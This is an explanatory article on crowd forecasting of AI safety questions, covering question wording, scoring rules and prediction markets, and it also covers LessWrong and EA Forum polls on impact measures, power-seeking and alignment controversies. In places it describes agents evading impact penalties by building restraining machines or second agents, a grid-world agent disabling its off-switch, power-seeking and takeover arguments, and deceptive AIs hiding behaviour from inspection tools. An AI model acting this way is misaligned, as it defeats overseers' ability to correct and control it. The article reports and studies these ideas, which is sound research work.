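# Crowd forecasting of AI safety and alignment questions on online platforms

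## How forecasting platforms turn a question about AI into a probability

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their answers into one number. People usually apply it to elections, wars and economic statistics, where anyone can check the answer within months. Since about 2020 they have also applied it to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and to AI alignment, the narrower problem of getting those systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The forecasts range from the fate of one Californian bill to human extinction by 2100.

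People usually quote such a probability without the wording of the question, the number of forecasters or their incentives. A reader who sees only "20%" can't tell whether it came from 800 people competing for prizes or from nine readers of a blog post.

The basic unit is the forecasting question, a statement about the future with a deadline, to which people assign a probability, a date or a quantity. A platform publishes the question, gathers answers and shows a combined figure. After the deadline, somebody declares what happened. This declaration, called the resolution, makes it possible to score the forecasts.

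### Writing a question that has an answer

In August 2024, California's legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) opened to forecasters on 6 August. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which observable facts count as a yes. According to Manifold's copy of the question, the answer was Yes if the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it before 1 October, and otherwise No.

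Most worries about AI are hard to pin down. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a "clairvoyance test", which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles to pass, because there is no settled way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. They recommend replacing such a vague question with a set of narrower, testable ones. Forecasters call this operationalisation, and it always loses some of the original meaning. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they seem important enough, which favours events that a government or a newspaper will report.

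Even with a concrete subject, the wording matters a good deal. Several platforms took bets or forecasts on whether the United States would regulate AI in 2026:

- Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute …?* stood at 21% in July, with 820 forecasters. An executive order was enough for a Yes, but the new requirement had to rest on a model's general capability and not on a particular use.
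- Polymarket, a real-money market, required a bill. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, a third-party listing, showed its price at 9% in June.
- Kalshi, another real-money market, also required a bill, with a list of qualifying restrictions on products that use large language models. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed 32% in March.

These probabilities were recorded months apart, so differences in question wording cannot explain the whole spread. Still, a journalist looking for "the odds of AI regulation" could have quoted any of them.

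The Californian question was binary, meaning that it would resolve as yes or no. For a date question, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, Metaculus has each forecaster draw a probability curve over a range of dates, usually leaving some probability for later dates. (Each platform question defines AGI in its own way.) A numeric question works the same way, with a range of quantities instead of dates. On a multiple-choice question, forecasters divide 100% among the options, exactly one of which must come true.

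A conditional question asks how likely something is if a stated condition is met. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people …?* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a combined 69% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would fall short. If the condition isn't met, Metaculus annuls the conditional question, which means it closes without an answer and nobody gets a score. Metaculus also offers conditional questions in pairs, one for if the condition is met and one for if it isn't, and always annuls one of the two.

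The gap between such a pair of forecasts can reflect other causes as well as the effect of the condition. Forecasters might give AI catastrophe a higher probability if Congress passes a strict safety law than if it does not, even if the law isn't dangerous, because a run of frightening accidents would make both the law and the catastrophe more likely. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical election in which one party's policies add three percentage points more to growth than the other's. Accurate conditional prices show a gap of only 1.4 points, because an oil discovery would raise growth and also help the other party win.

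### Who answers, and what they get for it

| Platform | What people submit | What accuracy earns | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum widgets, as on LessWrong | A click on a percentage bar inside a post | Nothing | Usually nobody |
| Metaculus | A probability or a curve | Points, medals, some cash prizes | Staff |
| Manifold | Trades in play money, called mana | More mana | Usually the question's author |
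| Polymarket | Trades in real money | Profit | A vote among holders of a cryptocurrency |
| Kalshi | Trades in real money | Profit | Staff |
| Good Judgment, Forecasting Research Institute | Probabilities, often with written reasons, from recruited panels | Fees or prizes | The organisers |

The probability people quote from a forecasting contest can include forecasts made too late to win a prize. The 2026 question about a federal AI safety rule was part of a contest for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Under the rules in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the forecasts standing on 17 January decided who shared $10,000, and later updates counted only towards Metaculus's leaderboards. The 21% probability in July therefore rested partly on updates that could not win money.

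The recruited panels draw heavily on superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a series of forecasting tournaments funded by the US government in the early 2010s, gave that name to roughly the top 2% of its participants each year. They are generalists with an excellent record on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, and the company Good Judgment now sells their forecasts. It also runs a public site, Good Judgment Open, where in early 2026 the crowd gave a 36% chance that a California ballot measure on chatbot safety would collect enough signatures. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits superforecasters alongside domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record.

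By late 2026, the crowd includes AI systems as well as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Metaculus excludes bots from its combined forecasts by default, but markets have no such filter. On Manifold's copy of the federal AI safety question, one account said in May that it had switched from No to Yes at about 31% because a new run of Google's Gemini model had returned 45%.

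### Combining the answers

The community prediction that Metaculus displays is the median of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. In a simplified example from its FAQ, three people report 80%, 60% and 20%, and the combined forecast is 60%. If the third person dropped to 1%, the median would stay at 60%, whereas a plain average would fall from 53% to 47%. Using the median protects the figure against eccentric forecasts, but it also means that a small minority who know something the others do not can barely move it. This matters on a subject like AI risk, where opinions fall into clusters.

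Old forecasts are also a problem, so Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it. That period was five or six days for the Californian question and is two and a half years for the question about a million deaths before 2050.

When the Californian question closed on 30 September, the community prediction of its 118 forecasters was 1%, and the answer was No. That forecast took little skill, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill on 29 September. The forecast from 9 August, the question's "spot scoring time", is more informative. A spot score counts only the forecasts standing at one chosen moment, normally when the site first reveals the community prediction. Metaculus hides the figure until then so that newcomers cannot simply copy it.

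### When a price is a probability

Prediction markets instead derive a probability from the price of a share. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 30% likely values that share at 30 cents, so they should buy at 20 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the event is 10% likely should sell, or buy No shares, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and it is a reasonable estimate of the probability if well-informed traders have enough money at stake.

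Each part of that argument can fail. Money tied up in a share earns nothing elsewhere, and this matters more the further off the deadline is. Take a trader who could earn 5% a year in the stock market and who believes an event one year away has a 1% chance. A Yes share is worth just under 1 cent to them today. A No share is worth 99 cents next year, or about 94 cents now. Since a Yes and a No together cost $1, this trader has no reason to act while the Yes price lies anywhere between 1 and 5.7 cents. A market price of 5% is therefore compatible with everyone in it believing 1%. For an event 24 years away that the trader considers a coin toss, the dead zone runs from about 16 to 84 cents. Interest on stakes narrows it, where a platform pays any. (Shares in human extinction have a worse defect, since no winner would be alive to collect.)

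Traders can earn very little by correcting a small error in a market's price. In one of the last trades on Polymarket's 2025 market on a US AI safety bill, someone put up $918 on No at 99.9 cents a share and could gain at most 92 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks the platform's trades. The market drew 499 traders and $110,000 in volume. By comparison, traders had put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power within the month, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column that also put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. AI safety questions attract little of the trading on these sites, so a price on one may reflect the views of a handful of people.

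Some traders already know the answer to the question they are betting on. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket tightened their insider-trading rules in March 2026, after Polymarket users appeared to have profited from advance knowledge of US military action in Venezuela and Iran. *Mantic Monday* defends insider trading because it makes prices more accurate, even if it is unfair to other traders. That seems right for someone who only wants to read the price, as long as the insider cannot also change the outcome.

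### Declaring what happened

A market price or median forecast predicts how a question will resolve, which can differ from whether the event in the headline happens. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, so the market on whether the United States would invade resolved No, and traders who had bet on Yes felt cheated. Kalshi leaves such decisions to an employee, while Polymarket leaves them to owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter tries to pick the answer that the others will pick, which is normally the true one.

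Manifold usually trusts the person who wrote a question to decide how it resolves. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* was to resolve Yes if a "substantively similar bill" became law, but not if legislators had gutted it. Metaculus required only passage and a signature. The governor vetoed the bill, but if he had signed a gutted version, the two sites could have given opposite answers about the same event.

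Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the rules fail to cover them. For the questions it considers most important, it can name a resolution council of one or more people who decide the resolution.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, works badly because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance scores 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

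A proper scoring rule is one under which people expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term before it is smallest, at zero, when r = p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

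Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes p but reports r worsens their expected score by (r − p)². This penalty is tiny when someone rounds a small probability down to zero. Someone who believes 3% expects a score of 0.0291 by reporting 3% and 0.0300 by reporting 0%. The penalty is the same for reporting 50% when one believes 53%. But reporting 0% rules the event out, and when the event is a catastrophe, the dispute is over whether its probability is 3% or zero.

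The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, and higher scores are better. A forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on binary questions, but the penalty remains severe. A forecaster who believes 3% and reports 0.1% makes their expected penalty about 55% worse under the logarithmic rule, compared with about 3% under the Brier rule. The limit also means that anyone who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance can't enter that probability.

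Metaculus rescales the logarithm into a Baseline score of 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. For example, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29…?* (2025) had to predict whether the community prediction on another Metaculus question, about mandatory safety checks for AI models, would exceed 35% eleven days later. The crowd gave this a 30% chance. The answer was No, to which the crowd had given 70%, so it earned 48.5.

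Prizes depend on a second measure, the Peer score, which compares each forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's. Metaculus adds up a forecaster's Peer scores across a tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus describes this method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. It works less well with few questions, because squaring the totals favours people who gamble and get lucky.

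### Calibration, and how far a track record reaches

One score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. With many questions, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gave 20% should happen. But a forecaster who knows that a fifth of bills pass can be perfectly calibrated by saying 20% every time, without helping anyone predict which bills will pass. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing between events that happen and those that don't. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus community prediction scored 0.108, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

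That is a good record, but it concerns events whose outcomes can be checked. It is doubtful how much of it carries over to claims about AI and the end of the century, partly for a statistical reason. The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country …?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) was about whether people would widely blame such a disaster on a cyberattack by AI before 2025. The 84 forecasters ended at 0.5%, and nothing of the kind happened. But somebody who had said 5% would have expected a No almost as strongly. It would take about 65 independent questions like this one, all resolving No, before the evidence favoured the 0.5% forecaster over the 5% forecaster by twenty to one. There is no such series of questions about human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to resolve the question as Yes.

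Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The institute has tried an alternative method called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. This gives them a reason to answer carefully, but the other group may also be wrong.

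Superforecasters practised and were selected on questions that resolved within months, where the past is a decent guide and it is sensible to expect little change. That habit has served them poorly on AI. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and machine, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% doesn't show poor calibration, since one such event in twenty should happen. But Alexander describes forecasters making the same error in the same direction every year, which is a sign of poor calibration.

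## LessWrong readers' odds on impact measures and power-seeking

In November 2020 LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI alignment, began letting users put a probability on any sentence. An author typed a claim into Elicit, a forecasting tool made by the non-profit Ought, and pasted the link into a post or comment, where readers could click on a bar running from 1% to 99%. In the launch post, Ought gave five reasons for the feature, which included making readers consider how far they agreed with an author and making writers state their claims more concretely, but not finding out who was right.

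A commenter then used the bars to poll readers on statements by Alex Turner, at the time a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Turner had ended *Reframing Impact*, his illustrated series of posts on how to keep a powerful AI from doing enormous damage, with seven statements and his credence in each (how strongly he believed it, expressed as a probability). The commenter turned each statement into a question. Readers entered their own estimates, but these were recorded in the widget, and copies of the series outside LessWrong include only Turner's numbers.

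### Penalising an agent for gaining power

An impact measure is a penalty meant to stop an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Earlier proposals mostly counted physical changes, but a bomb that goes off in an empty desert moves a lot of sand and hardly matters to anyone. Turner proposed that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. He called this ability attainable utility, which is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it acted as well as possible from its present situation.

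Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns the idea into a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The designers pick a second, "auxiliary" goal and penalise the agent for changing how well it could achieve that goal. In one version, the agent's total reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅).

Here R is the ordinary reward for the task, Q(s, a) is the attainable utility for the auxiliary goal after action a, and Q(s, ∅) is the attainable utility if the agent instead did nothing for a moment. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is.

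Suppose a paperclip-making agent's auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and doing nothing leaves it with an attainable utility of 10. Tuning its machine earns a reward of 3 and raises its attainable utility to 11. Building factories and copying itself earns 5 and raises it to 60. With λ at 1, the penalties are 0.1 and 5, so the agent tunes the machine, which nets 2.9, while expanding nets nothing. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 2.99 and 4.5, so it builds the factories. Turner advised starting with a very large λ and lowering it until the agent first does something useful. This is safe if every catastrophic plan involves gaining far more power, say ten times more, than the useful plans do.

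The hope that catastrophes need a lot of power rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. The conjecture is that optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps an agent achieve those goals. An optimal policy is the course of action that scores best on a goal, and a goal is unaligned if pursuing it as well as possible isn't what people want. Money, computers and staying switched on help with nearly any goal, so an agent that pursued such a goal single-mindedly would end up competing with people for control. Turner allowed exceptions, such as a goal best served by doing nothing, or one that directly values harm. If the conjecture is true, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, and its designers don't have to describe human values to it.

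Turner called an imaginary agent whose penalty tracks power in the everyday sense "AUP-conceptual". Actual formulas are easier to cheat. An agent under the formula above could build a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal, which would keep its measured power flat while its real power grew. Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goal and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that an agent could still get round the penalty if it could restrict its own future actions, for example by building a second agent to restrain it.

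### Seven credences and one sum

| Turner's claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, leaving aside whether training makes the agent pursue the objective it is given | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalise gains in the ability to achieve the agent's own goal than gains in the ability to achieve others | 65% |
| Some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for less-than-human agents, across an extremely wide range of real tasks | 65% |
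| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Agents that powerful reinforcement learning algorithms train on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% |

Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and AUP-conceptual an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if it is. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe. This is a minimum for his overall estimate that AUP-conceptual would prevent catastrophe, because the penalty might also work if the conjecture is false. But he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula exists.

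If a simple formula could exist only when the conjecture holds and AUP-conceptual works, then the chance of a formula given both is 25 divided by 59.5, or 42%. The chance is lower still if some of the 25% belongs to formulas that have nothing to do with power. So even assuming the idea is right, Turner thought it more likely than not that no simple formula captures it.

One critic in the comments doubted that the conceptual claim was worth much on its own, since "be nice" and "do what I mean" are also conceptual solutions to alignment. Turner answered that power, unlike niceness, looks definable without reference to human values. That seems a fair reason to work on power first, but the 85% is still not the probability that a program someone might run would be safe.

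### What would count as an answer

A forecast concerns something that people can check by a given date. A credence in a theory may concern an equally definite fact, but people may never find out whether the theory is true, and then no scoring rule can reward a reader for honestly answering 70%. Turner's claims vary considerably in how close they come to being forecasts.

The claim about how people feel impacted is the closest to an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Psychologists could ask volunteers how big a deal various events would be and, separately, how much each would change their ability to get what they want, and could have results within a year. They would have to decide how close a match counts as "describes", because Turner set no threshold.

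Experiments can also help test the claim about side effects. AUP first did well in tiny grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested it in large, random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, even though the penalty preserved its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal. The result was surprisingly good for such a crude penalty, but success in a simulated grid doesn't show that AUP would work on an extremely wide range of real tasks.

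Researchers would need a superhuman agent to compare penalties on one, and a failed test could be the disaster they were trying to prevent. Turner instead compared two penalty formulas in one small grid world with an off-switch. Under the older formula, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the revised formula, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. The revised formula therefore left more room for error, though it differed from the old one in several other ways.

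A formula would confirm the 25% claim if specialists agreed that it was simple and that an agent much cleverer than they are couldn't exploit it, but decades of failing to find one wouldn't refute the claim. Mathematicians can prove results about optimal policies in a stated model, but settling the conjecture also requires judging whether the model fits "unaligned goals" and how many of those goals are enough for "tend". The claim about AUP-conceptual is even harder to settle because nobody can build it. If a real system with a power penalty caused a disaster, a defender could always say that its formula had failed to capture the concept.

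The claim about trained agents at least concerns behaviour that people could observe. A resolvable version might read:

> By 31 December 2030, will a national AI safety institute publish an experiment in which researchers trained at least 20 agents by reinforcement learning, each on a different random reward, and at least 15 of them seized control of the simulation's computers from its human players? The question closes without an answer if no institute publishes such an experiment.

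Anybody could resolve this by reading the paper. But the answer could be Yes only because seizing computers was the easiest way to score in that simulation. It could also be No because the agents were too weak, or because being watched by researchers made them behave well. Someone could sensibly give Turner's claim 75% and this one 20%, so the answer would be weak evidence of whether his 75% was reasonable.

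The side-effects claim loses something else. A version written in 2020 might have asked:

> By the end of 2025, will a paper at a leading machine-learning conference report that AUP, with one fixed λ, at least halved a household robot's breakages on 40 of 50 chores, while the robot still completed 90% as many chores as it did without AUP?

The wording leaves out any damage that the experimenters didn't think to count. It also makes the answer depend on which research topics are popular. After 2020 the field turned to language models, and by 2024 Turner himself found the worry about robots smashing vases quaint, so the answer could be No simply because nobody had run the test. Annulling the question in that case would be fairer to AUP, but the forecasters would probably then get no answer.

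### What became of the ideas

Turner did not think a correct theory would be enough. When he published the seven credences, he also wrote that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He argued that companies in a race would cut corners, and that the first to set the penalty too low could ruin things for everyone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he expected people to set it too low. He had also come to think that maximising any objective was the wrong way to think about building a safe agent. In 2022, looking back on his doctorate, he called AUP pointless for aligning AGI, though he still admired how well it worked in complicated environments.

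His doubts about power-seeking were deeper. The best-known theorem, in the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, formalises a simple idea. In a small example, an agent can go left and be switched off, or go right and choose among three other final states. If rewards are assigned to the four states at random, the best state will be on the right three times out of four, so most reward functions make it optimal to go right and keep the options open. The paper proves results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries.

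However, the theorem covers optimal policies, which training does not reliably produce. Turner came to think that reward adjusts a network's behaviour during training without necessarily making the network want reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and in October 2024 he admitted that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad also questions how much such results support the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, which is a premise in Joseph Carlsmith's argument for AI risk. Another researcher who had moved on from impact measures thought the theorems were still useful because a formal paper helps persuade machine-learning specialists that alignment is hard.

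None of this resolves the 75% claim, since trained agents might seek power for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. But anyone who gave a high probability because of the theorem should have lowered it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had come closer to making a forecast when he recommended a grant for Turner. He wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to yield much concrete progress on what he saw as the core alignment problems. "Concrete progress" is also vague, but people could check after some years what the research had produced. In 2024, Turner himself judged that the work had not yet mattered for AGI, so Habryka's prediction has held up fairly well.

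### Names, anchors and missing answers

Readers noticed problems with the bars within days. Hovering over a bar showed who had given each answer, and one user worried that people would drift towards the answers of those they respected. Another had already felt "heavily anchored" by the existing answers. People could also change or withdraw their answers at any time. Elicit kept the history, but LessWrong showed only the answers that had not been withdrawn. An author could mark a question Yes or No on Elicit, but LessWrong did not display the result.

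Users in the same thread also predicted whether LessWrong would add a button for creating these questions to its editor by 1 July 2021. This forecast could be clearly settled because it had a deadline and an observable result. Habryka, who had some say in the matter, gave it a 60% chance. Others argued that people usually overestimate how much they will get done. The button arrived after the deadline, so the answer was No.

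People on LessWrong also used the bars for other purposes, including a list of questions about AGI. In January 2021, *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review* attached them to claims from the forum's best posts of 2019 and told readers to treat these "more like polls" than like Metaculus questions. Bird Concept, a LessWrong user who ran similar polls that winter, asked readers to click a number "to indicate your agreement with the claim". A click on 70% could therefore mean either that a reader gave the claim a 70% chance of being true or that they agreed with it fairly strongly.

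On 15 December 2021, a commenter on the launch post reported that the Elicit site for creating questions was down. LessWrong later hosted the feature itself. In *2025 Prediction Thread*, Habryka (2024) announced a version in which a user highlights a sentence in a comment and clicks a crystal ball. Readers can now hide other people's answers until they have given their own, but they have to find the setting and switch it on. One of the first comments was again a complaint about anchoring.

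Habryka didn't want site-wide scoring, because he didn't want people to worry too much about operationalisation. He promised to resolve the thread's own questions using his "best judgement". On whether a frontier AI system would be seen to copy itself out and run the copy in 2025, the named answers ranged from 1% to 80%. Some of that spread must reflect different beliefs about AI, but the rest could come from different ideas of what counts, and the two can't be separated without stricter wording.

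### Agreement on a scale

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, introduced its own built-in click-to-answer polls in April 2025, with a scale from full disagreement to full agreement. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, used them in June to ask about statements such as whether robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The three work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings.

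Some voters soon had trouble distinguishing agreement from probability. One neither agreed nor disagreed with the pretraining statement, because he thought robust alignment should work with or without such intervention. Tidmarsh pointed out that this view amounts to strong disagreement, since the statement says the intervention is required. He explained to another voter that 100% agreement meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not". On that reading, the midpoint of the scale means a 50% probability, and 30% agreement means 65%.

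Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh opened the second round on 30 July with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026). CaML told voters in this round that "% agree is your % credence". Read literally, 30% agreement now meant a probability of 30%. Two voters with the same belief could have followed the organisers' explanations and put their marks on opposite sides of the midpoint.

CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes on 15 statements and compares them with a 14-member panel's private answers to 14 of the statements. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal workings. The panel was nearly neutral, averaging +0.4 on the analysis's scale from −5 to +5, but its answers varied widely.

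The 84% in the first result is the share of voters who chose any point on the agreeing side of the scale, not the probability that such tools will fail. If every voter had thought the statement 55% likely, the share would have been 100%. CaML also acknowledges that a vote in the middle might come from someone who found the evidence balanced or from someone who had no idea.

The panel isn't much of an expert benchmark either. CaML describes most of the panelists as focused on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards the view that extra work on s-risks matters more than extra work on existential risks (+1.2), while forum voters leaned the other way (−1.2). Commenter Howie Lempel objected that close to half the panel seemed to work on non-human welfare or astronomical suffering, a far larger share than among alignment researchers generally.

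Vasco Grilo, another commenter, said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He advised clarifying the statements until they were clear enough for Metaculus to publish, though he accepted that fewer people would then take part. Until then he would put very little weight on the results, partly because he didn't trust forecasts made in a few minutes on such hard questions.

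## The 2020 AGI question list and the test of consistency

On 20 November 2020, soon after LessWrong introduced its clickable probability bars, the user Amandango posted a list of questions about AGI with a bar for each. The list covered points on which the forum's readers disagreed, such as whether AGI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Few of the questions have a deadline, and it may be decades before anyone can score the answers. But some are logically linked, so anyone can check with arithmetic alone whether a reader's answers contradict each other.

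AGI here meant a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The main definitions were these:

| Topic | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | AGI causes one, assuming that everyone now working on alignment carries on |
| Catastrophe without the alignment community | AGI causes one, assuming that everyone in that community stops all work aimed directly at safety on 20 November 2020 |
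| Arms race | Two years before superintelligent AGI, at least two companies, projects or countries are at the cutting edge, within two years of each other's technology, and competing |
| Decisive strategic advantage | One AGI or AGI project gets far enough ahead to take over the world |
| Researchers' agreement | By 2030, more than half of AGI researchers broadly understand the safety community's concerns and think that at least one must be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AGI |
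| Economic growth | World GDP doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year |
| AI winter | Before AGI, AI research goes through a slump in funding and interest that people commonly call an AI winter |

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah provided the definition of agreement, and the question about agreement is the only one in the table with a deadline. Settling the arms-race question would require waiting for superintelligence, then looking back two years and measuring a technological lead in years.

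The growth question is a proxy for the old argument over whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. It uses essentially the same test that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had proposed. Amandango chose it over a question about "slow" or "fast" development because people define those words differently. At 3% growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even the "gradual" case would be unprecedented.

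Even the headline question could be read in two ways, because Amandango did not say whether to assume that AGI arrives. One reader answered 40% and said part of the reason for not going higher was that AGI might never be built, for example because of a totalitarian world government. Someone who thinks AGI is 80% likely, and catastrophe 50% likely if it arrives, should answer 50% if the question assumes AGI and 40% if it doesn't.

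### Four answers that have to agree

Another reader noticed that four of the questions are redundant. Write A for an existential catastrophe caused by AGI, and B for the gradual case, in which a four-year doubling comes first. The list had bars for A, for B, for A given B, and for A given a sudden doubling. If gradual and sudden are the only two cases, then

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|not B) P(not B).

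By the law of total probability, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, so any three of the answers normally determine the fourth.

The reader intuitively put the chance of catastrophe after a sudden doubling at about 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%. For example, those answers could be 39% for catastrophe overall, 55% for gradual growth and 32% for catastrophe after gradual growth. The gradual case then accounts for 0.55 × 0.32 = 17.6 percentage points of the 39. The remaining 21.4 points must come from the sudden case, which has a probability of 45%, and 21.4 / 45 = 47.6%.

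The reader decided to enter the calculated figure. Someone replied that this was a mistake, because the order of the list is no reason to trust the first three answers more than the last. They suggested revising all four until they agreed, while keeping them as intuitive as possible. In the example, answers of 37%, 55%, 33% and 42% agree to within rounding, and none has moved by more than two points, whereas correcting only the last answer moves it by almost seven. A contradiction that looks large in one answer may therefore be a small error spread over several. The reply seems right, although someone who has thought hard about one of the four questions should change that answer less than the others.

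It isn't even certain that the original answers were inconsistent. A third reader objected that AI might well kill everyone before it had sped up the economy, in which case GDP never doubles in one year or in four. The bar for a sudden doubling assumed that such a doubling happens, so this outcome belongs to neither case. Suppose the person in the example gives it a 5% chance and sudden growth 40%. Then

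0.55 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.41 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.39,

and the original 39%, 55%, 32% and 41% fit together perfectly. A failed check can therefore come from a gap between the questions as easily as from confusion in the person answering them.

A further difficulty is that the average of several consistent people's forecasts need not be consistent. Sempere (2021), in *Daily commit*, saved a snapshot of forecasts from many platforms on 16 March 2021. In it, LessWrong's readers gave gradual growth a 61.1% chance, catastrophe after gradual growth 36.9% and catastrophe after sudden growth 47.0%. If growth must be either gradual or sudden, these figures imply a 41% chance of catastrophe. To see how averaging can create an inconsistency, suppose an optimist thinks gradual growth 90% likely, with a 10% chance of catastrophe after it and 20% after sudden growth, which makes 11% overall. A pessimist answers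 the same three questions with 10%, 50% and 90%, which makes 86%. Their average forecast of catastrophe is 48.5%, but putting their averaged answers through the formula gives 42.5%. The formula is therefore a rather poor test of a crowd's consistency, though it is a fair test of one person's.

### What one community is worth

The two questions about catastrophe, with and without the alignment community, drew the sharpest exchange in the comments. One forecaster gave a 93% chance of catastrophe if the community stopped work and 53% if it carried on. A critic pointed out that if the community's work prevents some catastrophes and causes none, these forecasts imply that it prevents about 43% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, since 0.93 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.53. If the work could also cause catastrophes that would not otherwise happen, the share prevented could be as high as 51%.

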